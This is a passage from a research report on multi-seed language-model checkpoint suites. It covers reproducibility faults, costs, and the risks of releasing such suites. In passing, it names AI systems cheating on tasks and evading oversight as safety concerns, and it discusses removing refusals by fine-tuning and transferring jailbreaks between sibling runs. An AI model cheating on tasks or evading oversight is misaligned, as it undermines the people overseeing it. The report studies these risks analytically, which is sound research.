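The subliminal learning team retrained the original Pythia-160M twice with its own seed, using two versions of GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training library. The settings were nominally the same, but the two versions lower the learning rate differently. In version 1.0, which van der Wal and colleagues used for PolyPythias, the learning rate reaches its minimum at around step 115,000 and stays there for the last 28,000 steps. In the newer version, it reaches the minimum only at the end, at step 143,000.

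The padding rows exposed this as well. Weight decay multiplies each row by (1 − ληₖ) at step k, where λ is the decay setting and ηₖ the learning rate. Over a whole run this gives

final length / starting length ≈ exp(−λ Σ ηₖ)

so the shrinkage shows the sum of all the learning rates. The rows had shrunk more in models trained with the newer version, and the sum was about 6 percent higher.

The difference may have affected behavior. The model trained with the newer version improved much less during pretraining at passing on and picking up preferences than the other PolyPythias and retrained models did. The version 1.0 rerun followed a similar course to the original. Both reruns used the same type of hardware, so the schedule is the most likely explanation, but one run of each isn't enough to rule out chance.

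Preferences transferred between the version 1.0 rerun and the original only about as well as between models with the same initialization but different data orders, so even this rerun was not interchangeable with the original.

### Known faults in other releases

In Stanford CRFM's list of downloads, the medium GPT-2 run with seed 21 is called Arwen. Michaelov and colleagues excluded seed 21 at both sizes because of a known issue with Arwen, citing a 2023 bug report about whether its progress from checkpoint to checkpoint was an outlier. They also found an odd checkpoint at step 256,000 in another medium run, Beren, so two of the five medium runs have a known problem.

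A researcher who downloads Beren's files can't easily tell whether the odd checkpoint is a damaged file or the result of something that happened in training. Each run has 610 checkpoints, so comparing the odd one with its neighbors would help. A checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) recorded when the file was first saved would show whether it had changed since. Stable training on mixed hardware was one of the aims of Stanford CRFM's project, so a record of which machines each run used could help explain faults like these.

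EleutherAI trained the Pythia models with 16-bit numbers, but Michaelov and colleagues ran them all with 32-bit numbers because of a known issue with the 16-bit format. The bug report they cite is about benchmark tests giving different results. Researchers who compare Pythia seeds should use one format throughout, or they could mistake a rounding problem for seed variance.

Chang and colleagues found another labeling error when they tried to reproduce Ai2's post-training of OLMo 2 1B. The model's page named the wrong base weights. Ai2's fine-tuned model had started from a different branch of the same repository. When Chang and colleagues used the weights named on the page, their model's refusals on harmful prompts had a correlation of 0.811 with those of Ai2's model, compared with 0.933 between two of their own post-trainings. When they used the correct branch, the correlation with Ai2's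 model rose to 0.949.

This could matter for interpretability too. Anyone who compares OLMo 2 1B before and after fine-tuning, as Labunets did for refusal, needs to use the branch that the fine-tuning started from. Otherwise some of the differences may not come from fine-tuning.

### What a release should include

Since code and a seed can't replace published weights, a suite needs both the weights and records that let other people check what they are. Each of the following would have prevented one of these problems or made it easier to find:

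| What to publish | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Weights at every saved step, including steps 0 and 1 | Reruns produce different models; the weight-seed runs were overwritten at step 1 |
| Optimizer records for at least some checkpoints | The leftover gradient had to be inferred; nobody can check the learning rate in DataDecide's overlong runs |
| The packed training data for each run, with a checksum of its order | The data-seed runs have unknown data orders |
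| The full settings file and exact software versions | Chang and colleagues had to reconstruct DataDecide's settings |
| The learning rate actually used at each step | Two versions of GPT-NeoX followed different schedules |
| The exact checkpoint that each post-trained model started from | The page for OLMo 2 1B named the wrong one |
| The number format used in training, with reference scores | Pythia's benchmark results can depend on the format |
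| Checksums of all weight files, and a list of known faults beside the downloads | Arwen's fault is in a bug report, and the cause of Beren's odd checkpoint is unclear |

A developer should also log anything that changes during a run. Marin, which develops language models in public, did this for its 32B model, reporting that it tightened a limit on gradient size at around step 56,400 and added a filter for unusually large updates at around step 72,200. Someone who had only the final settings would apply both changes from the start and so follow a different recipe.

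The developer should run the basic checks before release, while the original logs and machines are still available. Automatically comparing steps 0 and 1 would have caught the weight-seed error on the first day. The audit came about a year and a half after the PolyPythias paper, and it was possible only because EleutherAI had published those early checkpoints. If a suite included only finished models, outsiders could still look for shared padding rows, but they would have far less evidence.

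## How large the models must be, and what a suite costs

Every extra run and every increase in model size makes a suite more expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many small models and a few large ones. The choice depends on what is being measured, because some results from small models hold for larger ones, while other effects don't appear in small models at all.

### Choosing training text with small models

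DataDecide provides the most direct test. Its 25 corpora make 300 pairs, and Magnusson and colleagues checked how often small models picked the better corpus of each pair. They defined the better corpus as the one with the higher average score over three 1B runs:

decision accuracy = pairs in which the small models pick the 1B winner / all pairs

Comparing one 150M model per corpus correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better 1B model about 80 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing. "Better" here means a higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Each 150M run used about 2 percent of the compute of a 1B run. Fitting a trend through several small sizes and extrapolating to 1B did no better in any of the eight versions tested.

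Individual benchmarks differ widely from the average. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1B runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted the final ranking better than chance were 1B models partway through training. Small models predict rankings well on benchmarks where scores vary a lot between corpora and little between repeat runs.

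Better scoring can partly make up for small model size. Small models get nearly every programming problem wrong, so their accuracy is almost useless for judging which corpus is better for code. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the models gave the correct solution, decision accuracy on two code benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80 percent. The same change didn't help with two math benchmarks.

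Nobody has run this test for safety. In the jailbreak study, comparing one 1B model from each of two corpora gave the correct ranking of the corpora only 76.6 percent of the time, even though the ranking didn't have to carry over to another model size. So for jailbreak rates, variation between runs may be a bigger obstacle than size. Better scoring wouldn't help much, because Chang and colleagues had already nearly eliminated the noise from sampling answers.

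To test whether small models predict safety rankings, someone could give DataDecide's 150M-parameter models the same safety training. Chang and colleagues have done this for one corpus, and the base models for the other 24 are public.

### Similar development from 14M to 410M

Van der Wal and colleagues used PolyPythias to compare how models of different sizes develop. They tracked three measures through training: how well probes could read linguistic information from the model's internal state, how compactly the model stored that information, and how far the probes' directions moved between checkpoints. The average correlations between sizes were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94, and the team concluded that small models' stability is a strong indication of larger models' stability.

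That is reasonable for the general course of training, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Probe scores start low, rise and level off at every size, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The third measure roughly follows the learning-rate schedule, which has the same shape at every size. The comparison also ends at 410M parameters, and a 32B model is 78 times that size.

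The team also tested whether the training maps from small models could explain why some 410M runs failed. They defined the training states using only the smaller models, then repeated their regression for the final accuracy of the 410M runs. The regression explained 96 to 97 percent of the variance with states from the 31M, 70M or 160M models, but only 18 percent with states from the 14M models. The team still fitted the regression to the ten 410M scores, so they used the small models to define the states but not to forecast which runs would fail.

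Both failed runs among the fifty were at 410M, so a suite that stopped at 160M would have contained none. If size made no difference, the chance that both would be among the ten 410M runs would be (10 × 9)/(50 × 49), or 3.7 percent. This is weak evidence that larger models fail more often under this recipe, and training more seeds of the small models could not have revealed it.

### Effects that appear only in larger models

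A single run of each Pythia size revealed an effect that no multi-seed suite could have shown. Biderman and colleagues asked the models to multiply two numbers and compared accuracy on numbers common in the training text with accuracy on rare ones. The table gives the gap in percentage points when the prompt included four worked examples.

| Training step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
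| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap grew to more than 60 points in the two larger models but stayed below 15 in the smaller ones, probably because the smaller models could hardly multiply. Someone who studied only DataDecide or PolyPythias would have concluded that the frequency of a number in the training text matters little. Studies of small models could also underestimate the effect of dangerous knowledge in the training data, since a small model may be unable to use that knowledge however often it appears.

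The amount of training text matters too. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 7B models were still close to guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 210 billion tokens. A 13B model trained for longer improved suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. More seeds of the 7B runs would not have shown this improvement, because all of them stopped too early.

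### Ten runs at 7B

That study was mainly meant to measure how much benchmark scores vary between runs. All ten 7B models were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in initialization. Holding the data and its order fixed probably didn't reduce the variation much, since even 1B runs with identical seeds end up far apart.

The table gives the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over training. The last two columns show the difference between two recipes that a comparison on the same questions would detect 80 percent of the time, calculated with the earlier formula.

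| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Detectable difference, 1 run each | Detectable difference, 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
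| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 8.5 | 2.7 |

For HellaSwag, one run of each recipe is enough to detect a difference of about a point, so ten seeds would be a waste of money for anyone who cares mainly about benchmarks like this. For jailbreak rates at 1B, by the same calculation, a difference must be at least 13.6 points to be detectable with one run of each recipe.

Madaan and colleagues note that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95 percent confidence interval from a single run. This comparison understates the variation, because it sets one standard deviation against an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. On five of their 14 measures, including MMLU, the standard deviation between seeds is larger than one standard error.

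These results can't show whether jailbreak rates also vary less at 7B, because the models had no safety training. Post-training the ten models would have made it possible to test this. Post-training took about 30 H200-hours per model at 1B, so it would take perhaps 210 at 7B, or 2,100 for all ten. But Meta never released the checkpoints, so an outside team would first have to repeat the ten pretraining runs, which took about 153,000 hours in total on an older chip, the A100.

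### Reinforcement learning and agents

No public multi-seed suite covers long reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, or agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Some of the most serious safety concerns, including cheating on tasks and evading oversight, are about such systems. Researchers can't tell whether a model would cheat on a long task if it can't complete one, so the existing suites are of little use for studying these concerns.

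Some recent studies have repeated shorter reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model. Their estimates of seed variance disagree widely:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. Confirming a 5-point gain would then take 16 runs of each method, and a 2-point gain about 99.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and at most about 0.5 at 32B.
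- *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) ran a common method, GRPO, three times on math problems. The average over six benchmarks stayed between 49.5 and 50.2 percent, though the score on one math contest ranged from 24.2 to 26.5.
- *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a modified version at 7B. It measured how many contest problems a model solved at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO scored 43.3, 47.8 and 44.4 percent with three seeds.

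In the last study, the modified method beat GRPO with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. But its worst score, 46.7, was lower than GRPO's best, so comparing one run of each method with different seeds could have made GRPO look better.

Some of this disagreement comes from the tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) scored nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed that determines how a model samples its answers. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 points. Some of the tests are so small that one extra correct answer can raise a score by 3.3 points. Averaging over many attempts and benchmarks removes most of this noise, which is probably why *Bringing Value Models Back* found such stable averages.

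Training variance can still be the larger source of noise. In its Greek fine-tuning experiments, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gave every model the same questions and always took the most probable next token, so sampling added no noise. Variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar from the choice of questions.

The results from *Correctness vs Efficiency* suggest that scores vary less between runs as models get larger, but three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. All four studies measured success at math or code, and none varied the pretraining run, so they don't show how much cheating or deception would vary between seeds.

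### The price of a run

Training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. A 410M model trained on 300 billion tokens needs 6 × (4.1 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations. That is slightly more than a 1B model needs for 100 billion tokens.

Converting this to dollars is harder because rental prices vary widely. In early November 2026, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gave a median of $1.60 per hour for a group of chips that includes Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200, and $5.45 for the newest chips. The H100 usually costs more than its group's median. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) cites a market median of about $3.39, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) lists reserved blocks from Amazon at $5.97. Prices can also change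 quickly. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise in the H100's rental price.

The costs below assume $1.60 per hour for an A100 and $3.40 per hour for an H100, H200 or GH200. They could easily be off by a factor of two.

| Model and training text | Operations | Reported chip-hours per run | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, 300 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 (A100) | $4,100 | $41,000 |
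| 1B, 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 745 (H200) | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 4B, 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1,700 (GH200) | $5,800 | $58,000 |
| 7B, 210 billion | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 15,300 (A100) | $24,000 | $240,000 |
| 32B, about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million (H100) | $4.7 million | $47 million |

The 4B figure comes from *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data. *LinMix* trained ten 4B models for one table of results, each with a different data mixture or method. Training ten seeds of one recipe would have taken the same 17,000 chip-hours, so an ordinary research project can train a suite of models well above 1B parameters.

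The last row is Ai2's Olmo 3 32B, from late 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, including post-training and some lost time, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. Ai2 puts the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per H100-hour. The token count in the table is approximate and based on the 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of the 7B version's training.

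The final reinforcement learning runs took about five of the 56 days. If they used the whole cluster, repeating them once would cost around $420,000, so Ai2 could repeat that stage about eleven times for the price of one complete run. This would be a relatively cheap way to measure how much reinforcement learning outcomes vary, though only for one base model.

A project also uses compute on work that doesn't end up in the release. Biderman and colleagues needed 136,070 A100-hours to train one model of each size, but used 544,280 in total because they trained two versions of the suite and then retrained both with better settings. *LinMix* estimates that the whole project used about 51,000 chip-hours, compared with 34,000 for the experiments it reported. Extra seeds should need less of this additional compute because the developer has already found settings that work.

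DataDecide used about 820,000 H100-hours, which would cost $2.8 million at $3.40 per hour. At the speed Chang and colleagues measured, its 75 runs at the largest size, 1B parameters, would account for only about 56,000 of those hours. A budget based only on a suite's largest models could therefore be far too low.

### Storage

Storing checkpoints costs much less than producing them. PolyPythias added nine runs at each of five sizes. One model of each size makes 685 million weights, and each run has 154 checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, the total is

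685 million × 9 × 154 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.9 terabytes

Resuming training exactly also requires the optimizer state, which includes Adam's two running averages for each weight and, usually, a more precise copy of the weight itself. At four bytes each, these three values add 12 bytes per weight and bring the total to about 13 terabytes.

| Ten runs with 154 checkpoints each | Weights only | With all optimizer records |
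|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22 TB | 151 TB |
| 32B | 99 TB | 690 TB |

At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, the weights of the 7B suite would cost about $5,200 a year to store. Even the complete 32B suite would cost about $166,000 a year to store, compared with $47 million to train. Developers can reduce storage by saving the optimizer's records at only a few checkpoints. For the 7B suite, saving them at ten points in each run would add 8 terabytes, instead of 129 for saving them at every checkpoint.

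Downloading may be a bigger problem for users. The weights of the 7B suite would take up as much space as the GPT-2 release that Stanford's group offered to send on hard drives. But most studies need only a few checkpoints from each run.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Biderman and colleagues considered adding repeat seeds to Pythia but decided against it. They estimated in 2023 that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, called this "ruinously expensive", and judged that one copy of each model would have more impact. At about $2.94 per A100-hour, training 25 copies of all eight sizes would cost about $10 million.

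The decision to spend the money on a wide range of sizes has held up well. It let researchers see the multiplication effect at 2.8B and above and test how well small models forecast memorization at 12B, neither of which would have been possible with a suite of 25 small models. Many of the memorization studies needed only one run per size.

Extra seeds also have diminishing returns, because halving the error in a recipe's average takes four times as many runs. A new size, corpus or training method, by contrast, may reveal something nobody has seen.

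For a developer of large models, the main drawback of a multi-seed suite is probably the delay. Nine more runs of Olmo 3 32B would occupy the same cluster for another 504 days, and by then few people would still want to use the recipe. The developer could train several better models in that time.

These are good reasons not to repeat the largest model many times, but much weaker reasons for having no repeats at all. The 12B model accounts for 53 percent of the compute for one copy of every Pythia size, and the 6.9B model for another 25 percent. Training nine more seeds at each of 70M, 160M and 410M takes about 37,000 A100-hours, or $59,000 at $1.60 per A100-hour. PolyPythias did this and added two smaller sizes, for well under a hundredth of the $10 million.

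### What $250,000 buys

DataDecide trains every model on 100 tokens per parameter. With a fixed ratio like this, compute grows with the square of model size, because a model with ten times the parameters also trains on ten times the text. One 10B run therefore costs as much as a hundred 1B runs. At the prices above, $250,000 would pay for any one of these options:

| Option | Runs | Best use | Main weakness |
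|---|---|---|---|
| 410M on 300 billion tokens | 61 | Finding rare failures | Many abilities are missing |
| 1B on 100 billion | 98 | Comparing several recipes, or many corpora with a few seeds each | Some effects appear only in larger models |
| 4B on 80 billion | 43 | A precise comparison of two recipes | Little training text for the size |
| 7B on 210 billion | 10 | Measuring seed variance at 7B | Too few runs to compare recipes precisely |
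| 10B on 1 trillion | 1 | Studying abilities that need size and long training | No information about seed variance |
| 32B on 6 trillion | About 5% of one | Nothing without more money | |

Training 61 runs at 410M gives a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that affects one run in twenty. The 4B option has just enough runs to detect a 3-point difference in jailbreak rates between two recipes, if those rates vary as much at 4B as they do at 1B. With ten 7B runs split between two recipes, the smallest detectable difference would be about 6 points.

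For most safety questions, a mixture of model sizes is probably better than any single row. A suite of three 7B runs and 70 1B runs would cost about the same $250,000. The small models would give a reliable estimate of seed variance, and the large ones would show whether the main effect persists at seven times the size. Three runs are too few to estimate the seed variance of one score, but they can reveal differences across thousands of prompts, as Chang and colleagues' tests at 150M and 300M did.

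Branching from an existing checkpoint is cheaper still. Biderman and colleagues retrained four Pythia models on the last 7 percent of their training data, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 6.9B model, this takes about 2,300 A100-hours and costs less than $4,000. On one benchmark, the change reduced gender bias at all four sizes, but only the 6.9B model went from favoring stereotypical answers to favoring anti-stereotypical ones. A team could afford to repeat the branch with several seeds, but all the branches would share the first 93 percent of one run. Testing whether another pretraining run would respond the same way would require training a second 6.9B model, which costs about $54,000.

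## Risks and commercial objections to release

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back or see what anyone does with them. Critics of open release worry mainly about misuse, privacy and copyright, and companies also worry about helping their rivals. How serious these problems are depends on the models' size and on whether the training text is also public.

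### Misuse of small suites

A pretraining suite consists of base models and partly trained ones, which have never learned to refuse harmful requests. This matters less than it seems, because people can remove the refusals from any open chat model by fine-tuning it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have done this to thousands of open text models. It also cites evidence that modified open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These are documented harms from open models, but none of the examples involves a research suite.

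The usual test is marginal risk, meaning what a release lets someone do that they couldn't do with existing models and tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison and says most evaluations still don't make it systematically.

A 1B suite passes this test easily, because anyone who wants a model without refusals can already download the much larger Olmo 3 32B base model. Chang and colleagues note that they built their safety-trained models entirely from public parts, so anyone with the compute could make the same ones. They still withheld the models' answers to the jailbreak prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of releasing the weights may outweigh the added risk.

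Extra seeds add little risk if one run is already public. An attacker could pick the run that is best at some harmful task, but if scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs would on average be only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On the programming test that Madaan and colleagues gave their 7B models, that would be a gain of 1.7 points. The gain could be larger for a skill that only some runs acquire.

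Sibling runs could also help attackers, who could search for jailbreaks on a closed product's open siblings before trying them on the product. But in the 1B jailbreak study, prompts that reliably broke one model worked on another run of its recipe only slightly more often than on a model with a different recipe. An unrelated open model would therefore be almost as useful to an attacker. Releasing the product's own base weights would help attackers more, since jailbreaks carried over much better between two post-trained versions of the same run.

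### Misuse of larger models

The answer changes for a model more capable than any that people can already download. *Deep Ignorance* notes that by 2025 Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Companies protect such models with filters and account monitoring, which would not apply to released weights. For a frontier run, nearly all of the added risk would come from releasing the first set of final weights, and further seeds and earlier checkpoints would add comparatively little.

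OpenAI ran something close to a marginal-risk test before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The fine-tuned models were less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. Yet *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reads the full report as concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities. Both findings can be true, because a model weaker than the best closed systems can still be better than what was freely available before.

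One reply is to delay release. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier. If that gap persists, a frontier suite released a year or two late would add much less to what attackers already have. But if no other developer had released a comparable model by then, a danger that is unacceptable today would still be unacceptable, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

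### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a suite

A developer can also leave dangerous text out of the pretraining data. This is especially useful for a checkpoint suite because none of the checkpoints will have trained on the text. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, protects only the final weights, and anyone could use an earlier checkpoint instead.

*Deep Ignorance* removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents in the strictest version. The filtered 6.9B models did well on unrelated tests and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text. Defenses added after pretraining were more than ten times weaker. The paper acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, though good data for such fine-tuning may be hard to get. The filtered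 models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond data filtering by repeatedly adjusting the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their 1B model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained with data filtering alone.

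Filtering pretraining data may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies of language models, one of which tested models of up to 5B parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. However, Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that filtering doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. It's also unclear how to filter out hacking skills without losing the closely related skills that defenders need.

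A suite trained on filtered data is less useful for studying how dangerous knowledge develops, but it works for most questions about seeds. *Deep Ignorance* also released an unfiltered model for comparison, but not the documents removed by filtering. Releasing the unfiltered model was reasonable because it was weaker than other open models of its size.

### What successive checkpoints reveal about the text

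Checkpoints pose a privacy risk when a developer publishes the weights but keeps the training text secret, as a commercial lab would be most likely to do. If the text is public, anyone can read it without attacking the model.

Suppose an attacker has two successive checkpoints and wants to know whether a document x appeared between them. The attacker computes

change(x) = log p₂(x) − log p₁(x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the earlier and later checkpoints give to x. The attacker then compares this with the change for similar documents that were certainly not in the data. If x improved by much more than they did, the model probably trained on it. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) calls someone who compares models in this way a "snapshot attacker".

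Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, show why snapshots help, using a program that publishes a running average of its data after every batch. Anyone with two successive averages can recover the average of the newest batch t:

batch average = t × (average after t batches) − (t − 1) × (average after t − 1 batches)

One person's record is then hidden only among the others in its batch, rather than among all the data so far. The risk is less clear-cut for language models. Michel and colleagues tested their attack on a small image classifier, whereas two Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart have about a million training sequences between them, out of 146 million in the whole run. That narrows the search a great deal but still leaves each record hidden among a very large number of others.

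Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the best measurement for a language model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. Ai2's own run from the same seed, without the insertions, served as the control. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document only once.

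| What the attacker compares the model with | Chance of ranking an inserted document above one left out | Matched pairs needed to show that a collection was in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.9% | – |
| A checkpoint from before this stage | 60.3% | 87 |
| A run with another seed | 74.5% | 14 |
| The control run | 76.7% | 13 |

Guessing would give 50 percent in the middle column. The last column is for an 80 percent chance of detection. An earlier checkpoint clearly helps, and a run with another seed helps much more.

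A real suite would usually help attackers less than the third row suggests. The other-seed run in this experiment had never trained on the inserted documents, but the runs in a suite normally all train on the same corpus. Another run in the suite is therefore a good comparison only at checkpoints saved before that run reached the document.

Even with the control run, the attack detected only 3.8 percent of inserted documents when Banaei and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag 1 percent of the documents left out. If one in 500 of the documents tested were in the data, more than 99 percent of those flagged would be false alarms. The attack worked much better on short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site, detecting 52 percent when the threshold was set for that site alone. It also detected 79 percent of scientific papers that appeared eight times, though the sample was small.

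Saved checkpoints can reveal traces of training documents that later fade. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps, only about a fifth of the peak effect remained at the end. An attacker with a checkpoint saved soon after the document appeared would therefore have a signal almost five times as strong. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) also found that an early checkpoint can make membership inference more accurate, though outsiders can use this method only if the developer publishes such a checkpoint.

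Attacks on a single checkpoint are much weaker. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six on Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters, and none was reliably better than chance. The benchmark compares text the model read before a checkpoint with text it read afterward, so it depends on public checkpoints and public data order.

The measured risk at 1B is low for individual documents that appear once. It may be higher for larger models, which memorize more, but this experiment covered only one size. Extra seeds could also increase the risk that at least one model reproduces private text. If each run had a 20 percent chance of memorizing a certain passage, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten runs would memorize it would be 89 percent. Removing personal data before training helps with these risks, but delaying release doesn't, because a medical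 record is still private a year later.

### Copyright and the Pile

The results for collections matter more for copyright. A publisher with a few dozen articles might be able to show that a developer had used its work by comparing them with similar articles that were certainly not in the training data, which creates a legal risk for the developer. But the two sets have to be similar for the comparison to be fair. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the data with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9 percent of the time that the papers were in the data.

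Publishing the data order exposes a developer more directly to copyright claims, because it normally means publishing the training text. The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. The main host of Books3 took it down in August 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. Authors have sued several AI companies over training on Books3 or similar collections. In the case against Anthropic, a US judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

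A ruling that training is fair use may not protect a developer who publishes a corpus, because publishing it distributes copies of the works. PolyPythias used the standard Pile, so the shuffled text for each seed should contain the disputed books as tokens. Researchers still use the Pile, and Wang and colleagues built part of their 2026 benchmark on it. Versions without those books exist, but they don't match the data the Pythia models were trained on.

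New suites can avoid this problem by training on openly licensed and public-domain text. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of such text, and trained two 7B models on it. A developer could also publish a list of document identifiers in training order, so that anyone with lawful access to the documents could rebuild the batches. That would be less convenient, and some web pages would disappear over time.

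### Commercial secrecy

Checkpoints can reveal training settings that the final weights do not. For example, padding rows exposed the two Pythia learning-rate schedules. A rival who measures how much these rows shrink between neighboring checkpoints can reconstruct the whole schedule, or at least its shape if the weight decay setting is unknown. The developer can prevent this particular leak by deleting the padding rows before release.

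Other settings are harder to hide. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) estimates the optimizer's updates by fitting a smooth curve through the saved weights. In a test on a 70M-parameter model with checkpoints up to 1,000 steps apart, the estimates were only 6 to 8 percent too low.

The mixture of training data is probably the more valuable secret, and the evidence on whether weights reveal it comes from fine-tuned models. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small BERT and GPT-2 models on known mixtures of up to ten categories of text, then estimated the proportions from the weights. Using points on a path between the base and fine-tuned models, the average error per category was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 when assuming equal shares. Using the real intermediate checkpoints instead gave larger errors,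 0.074 and 0.121. In this setting, a rival who already has the base and fine-tuned models would gain nothing from the intermediate checkpoints.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also needs only the first and last models. It searches public text for documents that would move the base model's weights toward the fine-tuned ones. A news classifier trained on these documents reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent when trained on randomly chosen text and 88 percent when trained on the real data.

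Neither study recovered a pretraining mixture, which can combine hundreds of sources over trillions of tokens. A rival could still measure how well each checkpoint predicts code, mathematics or Chinese text, and look for sudden shifts that suggest the data changed. This seems likely to reveal something about the mixture, but how much is unknown.

Projects like Pythia and DataDecide have no secret recipes to protect, because theirs are already public. A company could most simply avoid exposing its main product's recipe by training the suite with a public one. Researchers would then learn less about the product, but they could still measure how much safety behavior varies between runs. The company could also wait until a recipe is old before releasing it. Some commercial developers have published checkpoints anyway. *Zamba* (2024) describes a 7B model from the startup Zyphra, which released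 a checkpoint from every 2,500 steps and urged other frontier developers to consider doing the same.

### Faster capability research

Suites also help people build more capable models, and some are designed to. When they announced DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues said it would help future work to "significantly reduce the cost of model development". A developer can use its results to choose a benchmark, model size and scoring method for comparing training corpora, and so spend less on choosing between them.

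No one knows how much releasing these suites speeds up AI development. The largest labs probably gain least, because every lab already trains many small models privately, as Magnusson and colleagues point out. Smaller developers can gain more, since they can't afford a thousand test runs of their own. A suite that helps only with safety is hard to release, because choosing data for safety and choosing it for performance require the same kind of comparison. The objection about speeding up development therefore applies even to very small models, unlike the one about misuse. But for small suites the effect is probably minor compared with that of the capability research labs already do.

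### Identifying a model's origin

A release can also make models easier to trace. Casper and colleagues list tracing as an open problem, because people copy and modify open models without telling the original developer. In the jailbreak study, a model's refusal patterns on 50 prompts identified its pretraining run 98 percent of the time, compared with a 1 in 75 chance by guessing. A developer or regulator could use such a test to check whether a product was built on a particular base model, even if they could see only the product's answers.

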